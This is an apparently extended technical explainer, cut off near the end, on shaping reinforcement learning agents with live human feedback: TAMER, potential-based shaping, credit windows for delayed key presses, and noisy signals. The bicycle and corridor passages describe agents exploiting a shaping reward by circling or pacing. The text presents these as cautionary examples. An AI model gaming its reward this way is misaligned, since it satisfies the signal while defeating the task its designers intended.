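# Delay, noise and inconsistency in live human feedback used to shape reinforcement learning agents

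## How does a person shape a learning agent, and what does a potential function guarantee?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Normally a programmer writes the reward into the task. In interactive shaping, a human trainer supplements or replaces that reward by watching the agent act and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where it means reinforcing successively better approximations of the behaviour the trainer wants.

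A person can shape a learning agent with live feedback without knowing how to program or being able to do the task, but learning then depends on someone whose reactions are slow, whose attention lapses and whose standards shift. Potential-based reward shaping, a mathematical technique dating from the late 1990s, lets an agent use extra rewards, even badly mistaken ones, without changing which behaviour is best. An obvious idea is to combine the two by turning the trainer's feedback into a potential, so that the trainer's mistakes would not change which behaviour is best. Judging this idea requires some concepts from both areas.

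### Learning from reward alone

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. It starts in cell 1 and can step left or right; a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The cells are the states, left and right are the actions, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The programmed rewards make up the environment reward, R, which defines the task.

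The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards ahead of it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal from cell 1 returns 0.9² = 0.81, and any detour returns less. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Under the best policy the corridor has these values:

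| Cell | Q(left) | Q(right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Moving right has a slightly higher value than moving left everywhere in the corridor, by a margin that depends on the discount factor γ. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) varies γ on a similar small grid. At γ = 0, only the step into the goal has any value. At γ = 1, all six entries in the corridor's table would equal 1, because an agent that wanders can still reach the goal eventually. The values would then not favor the shorter route.

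The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. One standard method is SARSA, whose name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After every step the agent computes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a learning rate and the bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent happens to walk straight to the goal each time. The first walk changes only Q(3, right), to 0.5. The second lifts Q(2, right) to 0.225. Only on the third does Q(1, right) move at all, to about 0.10.

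Eligibility traces speed this up. The agent keeps a number, called a trace, for every state-action pair. It adds one to the trace when it visits the pair and multiplies it by γλ at each step, where λ is another setting between 0 and 1. It then applies every correction to all pairs in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9, the first walk already raises the three "right" values to 0.33, 0.41 and 0.50. But traces can only spread a reward that the agent has found. In a large task that gives a reward only at the end, finding it may take a very long time, and this is where a person watching could help most.

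### Learning from a trainer

The TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is the usual starting point for work on live feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) assume that the trainer scores each action in each state according to a reinforcement function, H(s, a). The agent cannot observe H directly, so it uses supervised regression on the trainer's key presses to fit an estimate, Ĥ, called the trainer model.

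At each time step, the agent checks for any signal h received since the last step. If it finds one, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action it has just taken and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away or finished training. It then takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the new state.

In the corridor, suppose the agent steps left in cell 1 and the trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1. With a step size of 0.5, Ĥ(1, left) falls from 0 to −0.5, so the agent goes right the next time it is in cell 1. One press has taught it what would otherwise take several walks. The example also shows why Knox and Stone found that TAMER could manage without random exploration in their tasks, because disapproval lowers the score of the agent's preferred action until another action scores higher. They grant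 that this fails when the trainer does not know about an action or how good it is.

The agent's choice depends only on how the actions rank within a state. Ĥ can therefore be wrong about every score and still produce the same behaviour as H, if it ranks the actions in the same order. This helps because a model trained in small steps on a few dozen presses will rarely get close to the true scores.

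A TAMER agent also does not look ahead. It chooses the action with the highest predicted score, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the sum of discounted future rewards. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone's reason is that the trainer has already considered the future. Someone who approves of a step right in cell 1 does so because it leads towards the goal, so the signal is a complete judgement of the step, including its long-term effects. The agent therefore avoids the difficult problem of assigning credit for a reward that arrives hundreds of steps later, and only has to work out which recent action the trainer's press was for.

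This approach assumes a trainer who pays attention, understands the task and can see the consequences of an action more or less as it happens. Knox and Stone leave open what should happen when part of the behaviour is hidden from the trainer or when its results come late.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on a slow task and a fast one. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris at less than one action per second, so a press could refer to a single placement of a piece. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone's own SARSA agent, with eligibility traces, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Nineteen people trained agents on the faster task, Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The TAMER agents beat a SARSA agent tuned for quick learning. They also beat one tuned for performance over twenty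 episodes, but only for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well.

In Tetris, agents trained with human feedback improved very quickly, but they peaked far below methods that search directly over policies. Those methods learn nothing in the first hundred games or more, but eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines per game. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could get the agent to play any better.

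### Feedback as the objective and feedback as guidance

The agents in those experiments never received the environment reward, which Knox and Stone used only to measure performance. They write such a task as MDP\R, a Markov decision process (the standard formal model of states, actions, transitions and rewards) with the reward removed. The trainer's judgement is then the objective, so if the trainer prefers a car that rocks in the valley forever, that behaviour is correct. The trainer's mistakes still do harm because they pull Ĥ away from H, but the task gives the agent no other standard for detecting them.

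The low ceiling in Tetris suggests a different arrangement, in which the agent keeps the environment reward as its objective and uses human feedback to start learning. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried several ways to do this and report better final and cumulative performance than either source of learning alone. The environment reward defines a best policy independently of the trainer, so we can ask whether the feedback has moved the agent away from it. A potential function can protect that optimum, but it does not help a pure TAMER agent, which has no optimum apart from the trainer's wishes.

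The simplest way to use both human and environmental reward is to add them. Knox and Stone describe an earlier agent in a virtual kitchen, built by Thomaz and Breazeal, that maximised the discounted sum of the two. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "reward shaping" to mean adding an extra reward F to R to speed up learning. Shaping can fail badly even when F looks sensible.

### The bicycle that went in circles

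*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the standard cautionary case, in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since it earned the reward on half of each circle and received no penalty on the other half.

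The same problem can arise in the corridor. If every step to the right earns a bonus of 0.5, walking straight to the goal returns 0.81 from the goal and about 1.36 in bonuses, 2.17 altogether. Pacing between cells 1 and 2 forever earns 0.5 on every second step, which adds up to 2.63, so the best policy in the shaped task never reaches the goal. A trainer who praises steps toward the goal and says nothing about steps away from it would create this problem if the agent added the praise to its reward.

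The repair is to charge for going back what the agent earned by going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach to each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is, and define the extra reward for moving from s to s′ as

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Now add up F along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each term as the agent does. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), whose last part cancels the first part of the step before. Everything in the middle cancels in this way and leaves

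γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the last state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) survives. (In a task that never ends, the first term fades to nothing as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) The total shaping reward therefore depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards. For every policy, the shaped action value is the old one minus a constant for the state:

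Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the values of "left" and "right" cannot change which is larger, so the shaped task and the original have the same optimal policies, a property called policy invariance. Klassen (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because the identity holds for every policy.

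The derivation doesn't require Φ to be right. The sum would still collapse if Φ ranked the cells backwards, which makes this method attractive when Φ has to be built from unreliable key presses. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any addition not derived from a potential function can make a suboptimal policy look best in some task, unless one knows more about the task's dynamics.

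### Two conditions that are easy to break

The cancellation works only if the γ in F equals the γ with which the agent discounts its return. Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0, 5 and 10, and the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) although the agent discounts at 0.9. From cell 3, stepping into the goal returns 1 − 10 = −9, while pacing between cells 3 and 2 forever returns about −2.6, so the agent paces. If the designer uses 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, pacing returns −10 and stepping into the goal still returns −9, so the agent prefers the goal by 1, which is the goal's reward.

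The other condition concerns the end of the episode, where the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) is harmless if it is zero. For tasks with finite episodes, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) states the rule that every terminal state must have zero potential. Murphy's grid has a second exit, at the far end from the goal, that gives no reward. If such an exit were to the left of cell 1 and had a potential of 2, an agent in cell 1 would gain 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by leaving through it, against 0.81 for walking to the goal. A potential learned from feedback will not be zero at terminal states by itself, so Müller and Kudenko's program sets it to zero there. The program also caps the potential at 0.9 where the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Without the cap, the drop to zero on the last step could cancel that reward, which would leave the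 optimal policy unchanged but give the agent little signal for learning it.

### A potential as a first guess

Invariance guarantees that shaping does not change which policy is best, but it does not guarantee that the agent will find that policy in the time people are willing to wait. SARSA itself converges on the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state while gradually making fewer random choices.

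A short proof clarifies what a potential does in the meantime. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. One starts with action values Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Feed both the same experience, and at every step the correction in the brackets of the update rule comes out the same for each:

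r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + (terms that the two learners share)

The two potentials come from the shaping reward for the first learner and from the starting values for the second. Their tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any policy that depends only on the differences between action values, as nearly all common policies do, behaves identically for both learners. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, and notes that the proof extends to SARSA and to eligibility traces. The proof covers agents that store one value for each state and action, and Wiewiora leaves the analysis for continuous states open.

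So a fixed potential is a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. The best possible guess is the true value of each state under the optimal policy, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the three cells of the corridor. With those potentials, every step to the right, including the last, gives a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every step to the left gives an immediate negative reward (−0.17 in cell 2, for instance). The agent no longer has to look ahead. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already turned the task into this same short-sighted problem, which is a reason to hope that feedback would make a good potential.

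A badly guessed potential can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that in goal-directed tasks, an agent whose starting values lie below the true ones may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. The same results show that optimistic starting values keep this time polynomial in deterministic tasks. Müller and Kudenko train a potential on the cheap and often inaccurate judgements of a small vision-language model (a program that answers questions about images). They argue that wrong labels only reduce the gain in speed and do not put the final policy at risk. That is correct in the limit of endless training, but an agent that stops after a few hundred episodes has no such guarantee.

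### Potentials over actions

A trainer comments on what the agent does, and Ĥ accordingly scores actions as well as states. A potential over states alone cannot express "go right here". It can only make the next cell look attractive, and in Wiewiora's equivalent learner both actions in a cell start out level. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend the method to potentials Φ(s, a). In the version closest to the original the extra reward is

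F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The sum along a path collapses as before, but what it leaves is −Φ(s₀, a₀), and that does depend on the agent's choice. The shaped value of an action is now Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the better the advice rates an action, the worse the action looks.

Suppose the trainer's advice becomes a potential of +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left" in every cell. In cell 2 the true values are 0.90 for right and 0.73 for left. After shaping they are 0.40 and 1.23, so an agent that picks the larger value goes left, against correct advice. To restore the true order, the agent must add the potential back when it chooses, taking the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). At the start, when Q′ is zero everywhere, this rule follows the advice. As the agent learns Q′, the advice cancels out. An implementation that omits this step does not guarantee policy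 invariance, whatever the form of its rewards.

### Four faults in the signals

All of this holds for a Φ fixed in advance. A dynamic potential, which changes while the agent learns, needs a separate argument. A potential built from live feedback also inherits any errors introduced between the trainer's judgement and the fitted Ĥ.

Delay is the time between an agent's action and the trainer's response to it. The Mountain Car agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts in under 200 milliseconds, so every press arrived after the agent had begun another step. They therefore spread each signal over a credit window of recent steps. An error is a press that doesn't match what the trainer would say on reflection, because their finger slipped or they misread the situation.

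Drift is a change in the trainer's standard. Knox and Stone call H "a moving target" because they conjecture that trainers expect more as the agent improves, so a step that earned praise in the first minute might earn none in the tenth. Fatigue accompanies drift. A tired trainer presses less often, and the agent cannot tell whether silence means that its behavior is fine or that the trainer isn't watching.

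Two trainers can disagree even when both are consistent and know the task. Suppose one trainer in the corridor approves of every step to the right, and another approves only of reaching the goal and presses "bad" for anything else. For a step right in cell 1, the first gives +1 and the second gives −1. A regression fitted to both sets of signals predicts zero, a score that neither trainer would give.

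## How is a late signal matched to the action it was meant for?

In the corridor example, the trainer pressed "bad" before the agent moved again, so the press clearly referred to the last step. A faster agent would have taken several more steps by then and would need a way to work out which step the trainer meant.

### Where the time goes

Knox and Stone attribute the delay to the time the trainer takes to judge the behaviour and then to deliver the judgement. The trainer also has to notice the behaviour first, which can be roughly timed from recordings of brain activity. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey that covers feedback read directly from brain signals, an error produces a negative voltage peak at the scalp after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive peak after 200 to 500. Robots add further lag because the body starts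 to move some time after the program has chosen an action.

For the total delay, TAMER relied on a psychology experiment in William Hockley's 1984 paper, *Analysis of Response Time Distributions in the Study of Cognitive Processes*. Knox and Stone reproduce one of its figures, which shows how long one participant took to answer correctly that an item was missing from a set. The participant searched either a visual display or their own memory. When Hockley enlarged the set in the visual task, even the fastest answers took longer. In the memory task, the fastest answers took about as long as before, but the slow ones became slower.

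The figure supports the lower limit of 0.2 seconds that Knox and Stone set on a trainer's reaction. It is less useful for the upper limit, because searching for an item is a different task from judging whether a car is swinging the right way. It also suggests that no single delay fits a whole session. If harder searches take longer, a trainer will probably respond to an obvious blunder sooner than to a doubtful move. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which combines TAMER with deep reinforcement learning, also assumes that the delay varies, and lists the trainer's concentration and the complexity of states and actions among the factors that affect it.

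In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), Mathewson and Pilarski report a delay of about 20 time steps, or 660 milliseconds, between a robot's movement and the response of the person controlling and evaluating it. Because their participants did both at once, the delay may be longer than for someone who only watches and evaluates, as a TAMER trainer does. Still, it is outside the range of delays that Knox and Stone allowed for in Mountain Car.

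### From a delay to a share of credit

Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to a single action. They don't know which one, so they describe the trainer's delay by a probability density f(x), where x is the number of seconds between the action and the press. Suppose a time step began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The credit for that step is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, which is the area under the density between those two times:

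cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The credits of all the steps add up to 1. The agent only has to store recent steps, because older ones get almost no credit.

In Mountain Car a step lasts about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone used a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The density is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside that range and zero outside it. Counting back from a press at the end of a step:

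- The latest step covers 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press, which lies entirely outside the range, so its credit is 0.
- The step before it covers 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. Only the part from 0.20 to 0.30 lies in the range, so its credit is 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25.
- The next two steps back lie completely inside the range and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each.

The agent then uses the credits to correct its trainer model. In these experiments the model is linear: it describes each state and action by a list of numbers, called features, and predicts the trainer's score as a weighted sum of them. Write v for the features and w for the weights. After a press h the agent blends the features of the recent steps in proportion to their credits, compares the prediction for the blend with the press, and adjusts the weights:

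v̄ = Σ cᵢvᵢ

error = h − w·v̄

w ← w + α × error × v̄

Suppose every state-action pair has its own feature, all weights start at zero, α is 0.5, and the trainer presses "good", worth +1. The prediction for the blend is 0, so the error is 1. The scores of the three credited steps rise by 0.125, 0.19 and 0.19, and the score of the latest step does not change.

If a trainer takes 0.7 seconds to react, the intended step covers the time from 0.60 to 0.75 seconds before the press, just outside the range. That step gets no credit, and the three steps after it share the whole signal. The agent can also treat a trainer who reacts in time as late. In the published pseudocode, it collects presses once per step and measures the delay from the moment of collection, so a press made just after a step begins isn't collected for almost 150 milliseconds. A reaction of 0.5 seconds can then count as nearly 0.65.

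### A fast task and a slow one

The Mountain Car trainers nevertheless did well on average. Each of the nineteen trained three agents for twenty episodes, and Knox and Stone discarded the first agent as practice. Over a full run, the remaining agents collected more total reward on average than either SARSA agent. The five best trainers produced agents that beat both SARSA agents throughout, while agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the SARSA agent tuned for twenty episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

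Knox and Stone did not report a run without the credit window, so the experiment doesn't show how much the window contributed. Mountain Car may also be a forgiving test of late feedback. A good run takes about 120 steps and contains only a few swings, so the same push is right for many steps in a row. When a press comes two steps late, the car is usually still taking the same action in a similar position.

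Tetris was slow enough for the agent to apply each feedback press to the last placement, so it needed no time window for assigning credit. In Knox and Stone's experience, a trainer can label individual actions when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. They did not look for the exact threshold, but in 2010 they gave one step per second as a rough point at which to start spreading credit over multiple actions.

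Delay therefore probably doesn't explain the low ceiling in Tetris. For a public demonstration in 2010, Knox and Stone used an improved algorithm, and *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* reports final scores five to ten times as high as before. This observation is informal, but it suggests that the first agent's design limited the scores more than its trainers did.

Designers can also remove the problem by slowing the task down. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one method that pauses the agent at every step to give the person time to respond. With a pause of one second per step, a Mountain Car episode of 120 steps would take more than two minutes instead of 18 seconds. Knox and Stone object that slowing a task may change its character, and may be impossible in the physical world, as with a helicopter in flight.

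### Three versions of the rule

The published accounts of TAMER's credit rule differ slightly. In the 2009 pseudocode, each press leads to one correction, computed on the blended features. In a footnote to their 2010 paper, Knox and Stone instead describe the same method as using each press to label several training samples, one for each recent step, with each sample weighted by its credit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they report changing the rule so that the agent creates one sample per time step, with a single label that combines all the presses giving credit to that step. They describe the old rule there as they had in 2010, which doesn't match the 2009 pseudocode.

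This sounds like bookkeeping, but it affects what the model can learn. Suppose the density is right and the trainer is equally likely to respond to any action. A press then refers to step i with probability cᵢ, and its average value, given the recent steps, is

Σ cᵢH(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The 2009 rule compares the press with Σ cᵢĤ(sᵢ, aᵢ). When Ĥ equals H, the two agree on average, so the corrections cancel out. With enough presses, the rule can therefore find each action's score without identifying which action any one press was for.

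The rule as described in 2010 pulls every step in the window towards the full value of the press. Each step's score then becomes a mixture of what the trainer thinks of that step and what the trainer thinks of its neighbours. With the Mountain Car credits, and presses spread evenly over time, the step's own share is 0.25² + 0.375² + 0.375², or about 34 per cent. If a bad action, worth −1, always occurs among good ones worth +1, its learned score is

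0.34 × (−1) + 0.66 × (+1) ≈ +0.31

An untried alternative in the same state still has a score of 0. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would keep choosing the bad one, even though its trainer had judged every step correctly and the density was right.

In its simplest form, the 2012 rule blurs neighbouring steps in the same way. It also adds up presses that fall on the same step, so pressing "good" three times during a long action can produce a label of 3. The survey on intrinsic feedback calls the two approaches "individual" and "aggregate" reward, and notes that researchers have hardly explored which delay density works best.

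### Why late signals do not average out

If a trainer presses the wrong key at random one time in five, the average signal for a bad step is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6, which is weaker than the intended −1 but still negative. A consistent delay can make the average positive, and more training does not correct this.

Suppose every walk through the corridor begins with a step left into the wall, followed by three steps right. The trainer judges each step correctly, but each signal arrives one step late, so the "bad" for the step left is always credited to the step right from cell 1. With a step size of 0.5, Ĥ(1, right) falls to −0.5 on the first walk, −0.75 on the second and −0.875 on the third. It approaches −1, although the trainer approves of that step every time.

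When feedback is shifted by one step, the model learns for each action the trainer's average opinion of the action before it. If the preceding actions varied at random, that average would be the same for "left" and "right", so the agent would learn no preference between them, right or wrong. In a real task, the preceding action helps determine the agent's state, so the order of actions is seldom random. One experiment with a Mario game treats delay as noise and so leaves out this dependence between successive actions.

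The 2009 rule cannot detect a wrong density. Its prediction is an average over the steps in its window. If the intended step always lies just outside the window, the agent can still match its predictions to the presses by giving the later steps suitable scores. When the actions follow a fixed order, the match can be perfect, and the prediction error then shrinks to zero even though the agent has assigned the feedback to the wrong steps.

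Delay does less harm when the agent repeats an action. Once Ĥ(1, right) has fallen below Ĥ(1, left) in the corridor, a greedy agent keeps stepping left. The late "bad" for one step left is then credited to another step left, and the score of "left" begins to fall as it should. Delay therefore does the most harm where actions change quickly.

### A window compared with a trace

An eligibility trace also spreads one signal over many earlier steps, but unlike a credit window, it gives the most weight to the latest step. The table compares the two for steps of 150 milliseconds. The trace has γ = λ = 0.9, so its weight is multiplied by 0.81 for each step back, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The middle column uses a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which Knox and Stone give as an example of a density, shifted here to start at 0.2 seconds.

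| Time before the press (seconds) | Uniform window, 0.2 to 0.6 | Gamma curve from 0.2 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Earlier | 0 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The trace gives its largest weight to a step that began 150 milliseconds before the key press, too late for the trainer to have reacted to it. Almost a quarter of the total weight falls within the last 0.2 seconds, which covers that step and part of the one before. Traces favor recent actions because the action immediately before a reward often did most to cause it, but a trainer's key press is usually a response to something earlier.

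The trace has an advantage over the uniform window when trainers are slow. If a trainer takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the trace gives the intended step a weight of 0.08, while the uniform window gives it none. The gamma curve gives that step 0.17 and gives no credit to steps that are too recent, but it puts 42 per cent of the credit on steps more than 0.75 seconds old. A narrow window works well if the designer has guessed the delay correctly but fails completely otherwise. A wide window seldom misses the intended step, although each step in it receives only a weak signal.

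A trace also decays per step, whereas a window is measured in seconds. If a designer makes the agent take ten times as many steps per second, the window still covers the same length of time, but the trace covers a tenth of what it did before. Discount factors apply per step too. Knox and Stone calculate in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that with 5-millisecond steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one second ahead counts for only about 0.134 of its value.

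### A robot that moves late

On a physical robot, the agent's record of what it did can differ from what the trainer saw. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It chose among these actions based on the distance and direction of an object that the trainer moved around the room. The trainer gave feedback with a presentation remote, using one button for +1 and another for −1.

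The credit window was uniform between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds, and moving forward or staying still lasted 1.5 seconds, so most presses are easy to assign to a single action. A press more than 0.8 seconds after an action began gives that action all the credit. A press in the first 0.2 seconds gives all the credit to the previous action, and a press between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds splits it between the two. Knox and colleagues used the aggregate rule, which adds up the presses, and some of the learned scores reached 5 or more.

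When the agent changed actions, Nexi needed time to accelerate, so the trainer still saw the old movement after the agent had begun recording the new one. Suppose the agent switches from moving forward to turning right, but the robot visibly rolls forward for another half second (Knox and colleagues do not say how long the lag was). The trainer likes the forward motion seen 0.3 seconds after the switch and presses "good" at 0.9 seconds. The window covers 0.1 to 0.7 seconds after the switch, when the recorded action is already the turn. The turn therefore gets the praise, because the window correctly allows for the trainer's reaction time but does not allow for the robot's lag.

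Knox and colleagues chose the long durations so that each action would be visible long enough to judge. They also made the robot repeat its previous action whenever several actions had the same predicted score. This reduced changes of action early in training, when the model had learned little and ties were common. The drawback was that the robot moved slowly. At 0.15 radians per second, a full turning action covers at most about 21 degrees, and a forward action covers about 11 centimetres.

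The trainer taught Nexi five behaviours, changing only the feedback and the movements of the object:

| Behaviour | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|
| Go to the object | 27.3 |
| Stop at conversational distance | 9.5 |
| Turn to face away from the object | 5.9 |
| Turn from side to side unless the object is in front ("toy tantrum") | 4.7 |
| Move as if the object repelled it from behind ("magnetic control") | 7.3 |

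The training times do not show how much the longer actions helped. The first behaviour took longest, but Knox and colleagues taught the others after more practice, with a better training strategy and a new alarm that sounded when the motion-capture cameras lost sight of the object. Before they added the alarm, the agent sometimes kept acting on the object's last known position while the trainer judged its actions by the real position, and this caused more failed sessions than any other problem. The only trainer was also the first author, who knew exactly how the credit rule worked and could time the presses to suit it.

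Knox and colleagues planned to avoid part of the delay by having Nexi signal its next action in advance. A trainer could then disapprove before the robot moved, so the robot could also learn that a harmful action was bad without trying it.

### Faster agents and wrong guesses about delay

In the late 2010s, researchers extended TAMER to video games by replacing its linear model with a deep neural network. Their agent learned the Atari game Bowling from screen images at about 20 frames per second. At that rate, even the 0.4-second window from Mountain Car would cover eight frames. The trainers gave one signal roughly every 25 frames, or about 1,000 in a 15-minute session.

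The agent stored each signal together with every step in its credit window and used the stored pairs for further training every ten steps. This gets more training from a limited number of presses, but the agent also learns from a wrongly matched press many times. The rule treated each step in the window as a separate sample, as in the 2010 description, so the blurring between neighbours applies here too.

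The method still worked well. Nine people trained agents for 15 minutes each, after ten minutes of practice. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Five other people trained agents with the original linear TAMER, and those agents learned nothing useful. The researchers attributed this to the linear model, which could not handle raw images. This is good evidence that a deep trainer model can learn from delayed presses, but it does not show whether the choice of window mattered.

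*DQN-TAMER* treats the delay as a random number of steps drawn from a probability distribution. When existing learning algorithms ignored the delay and applied each signal to the current step, human feedback could make them perform worse than they did without any feedback. The new method still succeeded when the distribution it assumed differed from the actual one. This fits how the credit window works, since an inaccurate density does limited harm as long as it gives the intended step a reasonable share of the credit. The harm can be greater if the density excludes that step, because the step then receives no credit.

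### When the person waits

Delays of a second or less come mostly from human reaction time. People also wait to see what happens, which can delay their feedback much longer. Recent work on robots has studied this with people who take control of the robot or push it instead of pressing a button.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that many people corrected a robot only very late in its movement, and that these corrections carried less information because little of the task remained. In the same study, a model that combined the moment of the correction with the place where the person first touched the robot inferred the person's goal more accurately than a model using either alone, at least for earlier corrections. It could do so before the person had finished the correction. TAMER's credit rule uses the time of a press only to find its target, not to infer anything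 from the trainer's wait.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies imitation learning in which an agent learns to copy an expert who takes over when it makes mistakes. In one example, a robot drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues saw such delays arise naturally, either because the expert did not react in time or because the expert noticed a small mistake and waited to see whether the agent would recover.

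An earlier method marks all states in a short window before each takeover as bad. With a 30-step window this worked poorly, apparently because the window contained harmless actions as well as harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues instead learn a cost for each action, assuming that the expert takes over when the total cost of recent steps exceeds what the expert will tolerate. A stretch of behaviour that ended in a takeover must then have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided the expert was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second. The agent learns the costs from many such comparisons, so an action that also appears in many stretches without a takeover cannot have a high cost. Like TAMER's 2009 rule, the method relies on other examples to identify which step in a window was responsible.

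In a simulated highway task, 34 per cent of runs with this method ended in a crash or another driving failure, compared with 85 per cent for a standard method that copies the expert's takeovers. The gains were smaller in two other driving tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of lateness by itself, using a simulated humanoid and a program in place of the expert. Given equal amounts of data, the standard method earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers came early, 3,714 when they came after an average delay and 3,343 when they came late.

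The method takes the delay from the expert's ratings instead of learning it. After each takeover, the expert rates its lateness on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that is already unavoidable. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these ratings with the level of delay they had asked the expert to aim for, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34 to 58 per cent. A trainer who presses a button about once a second would struggle to rate every press, but could perhaps rate a sample afterwards. Zhu and colleagues also expect experts to intervene later as the agent improves, because they come to trust it to correct its own small mistakes. If button-pressing trainers do the same, a credit window that fits them at the start of a session will be too short by the end.

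## What do mistaken, missing and mostly positive signals do to the trainer model?

Even if the agent credits every key press to the right action, the trainer may have hit the wrong key, pressed nothing, or praised an action that deserved less. More feedback corrects some of the resulting errors in the trainer model, Ĥ, and entrenches others.

### Random mistakes

Suppose the trainer means to press h, which is +1 or −1, but hits the opposite key with probability ε, whatever the state and action. The average signal is then

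(1 − ε)h + ε(−h) = (1 − 2ε)h

If a fraction ε of the trainer's presses are wrong, the gap between the scores of a good action and a bad one is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The good action still scores higher as long as ε is below one half. If two presses in five are wrong, for instance, 20 per cent of the gap remains. A TAMER agent needs only the order of the actions, so with enough presses it would behave as if the trainer had made no mistakes.

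The number of presses the trainer model needs rises steeply as each press becomes less reliable. If a trainer judges the same action five times and each press is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. If each press is right only 55 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right about 59 per cent of the time, and reaching 94 per cent would take roughly 240 presses.

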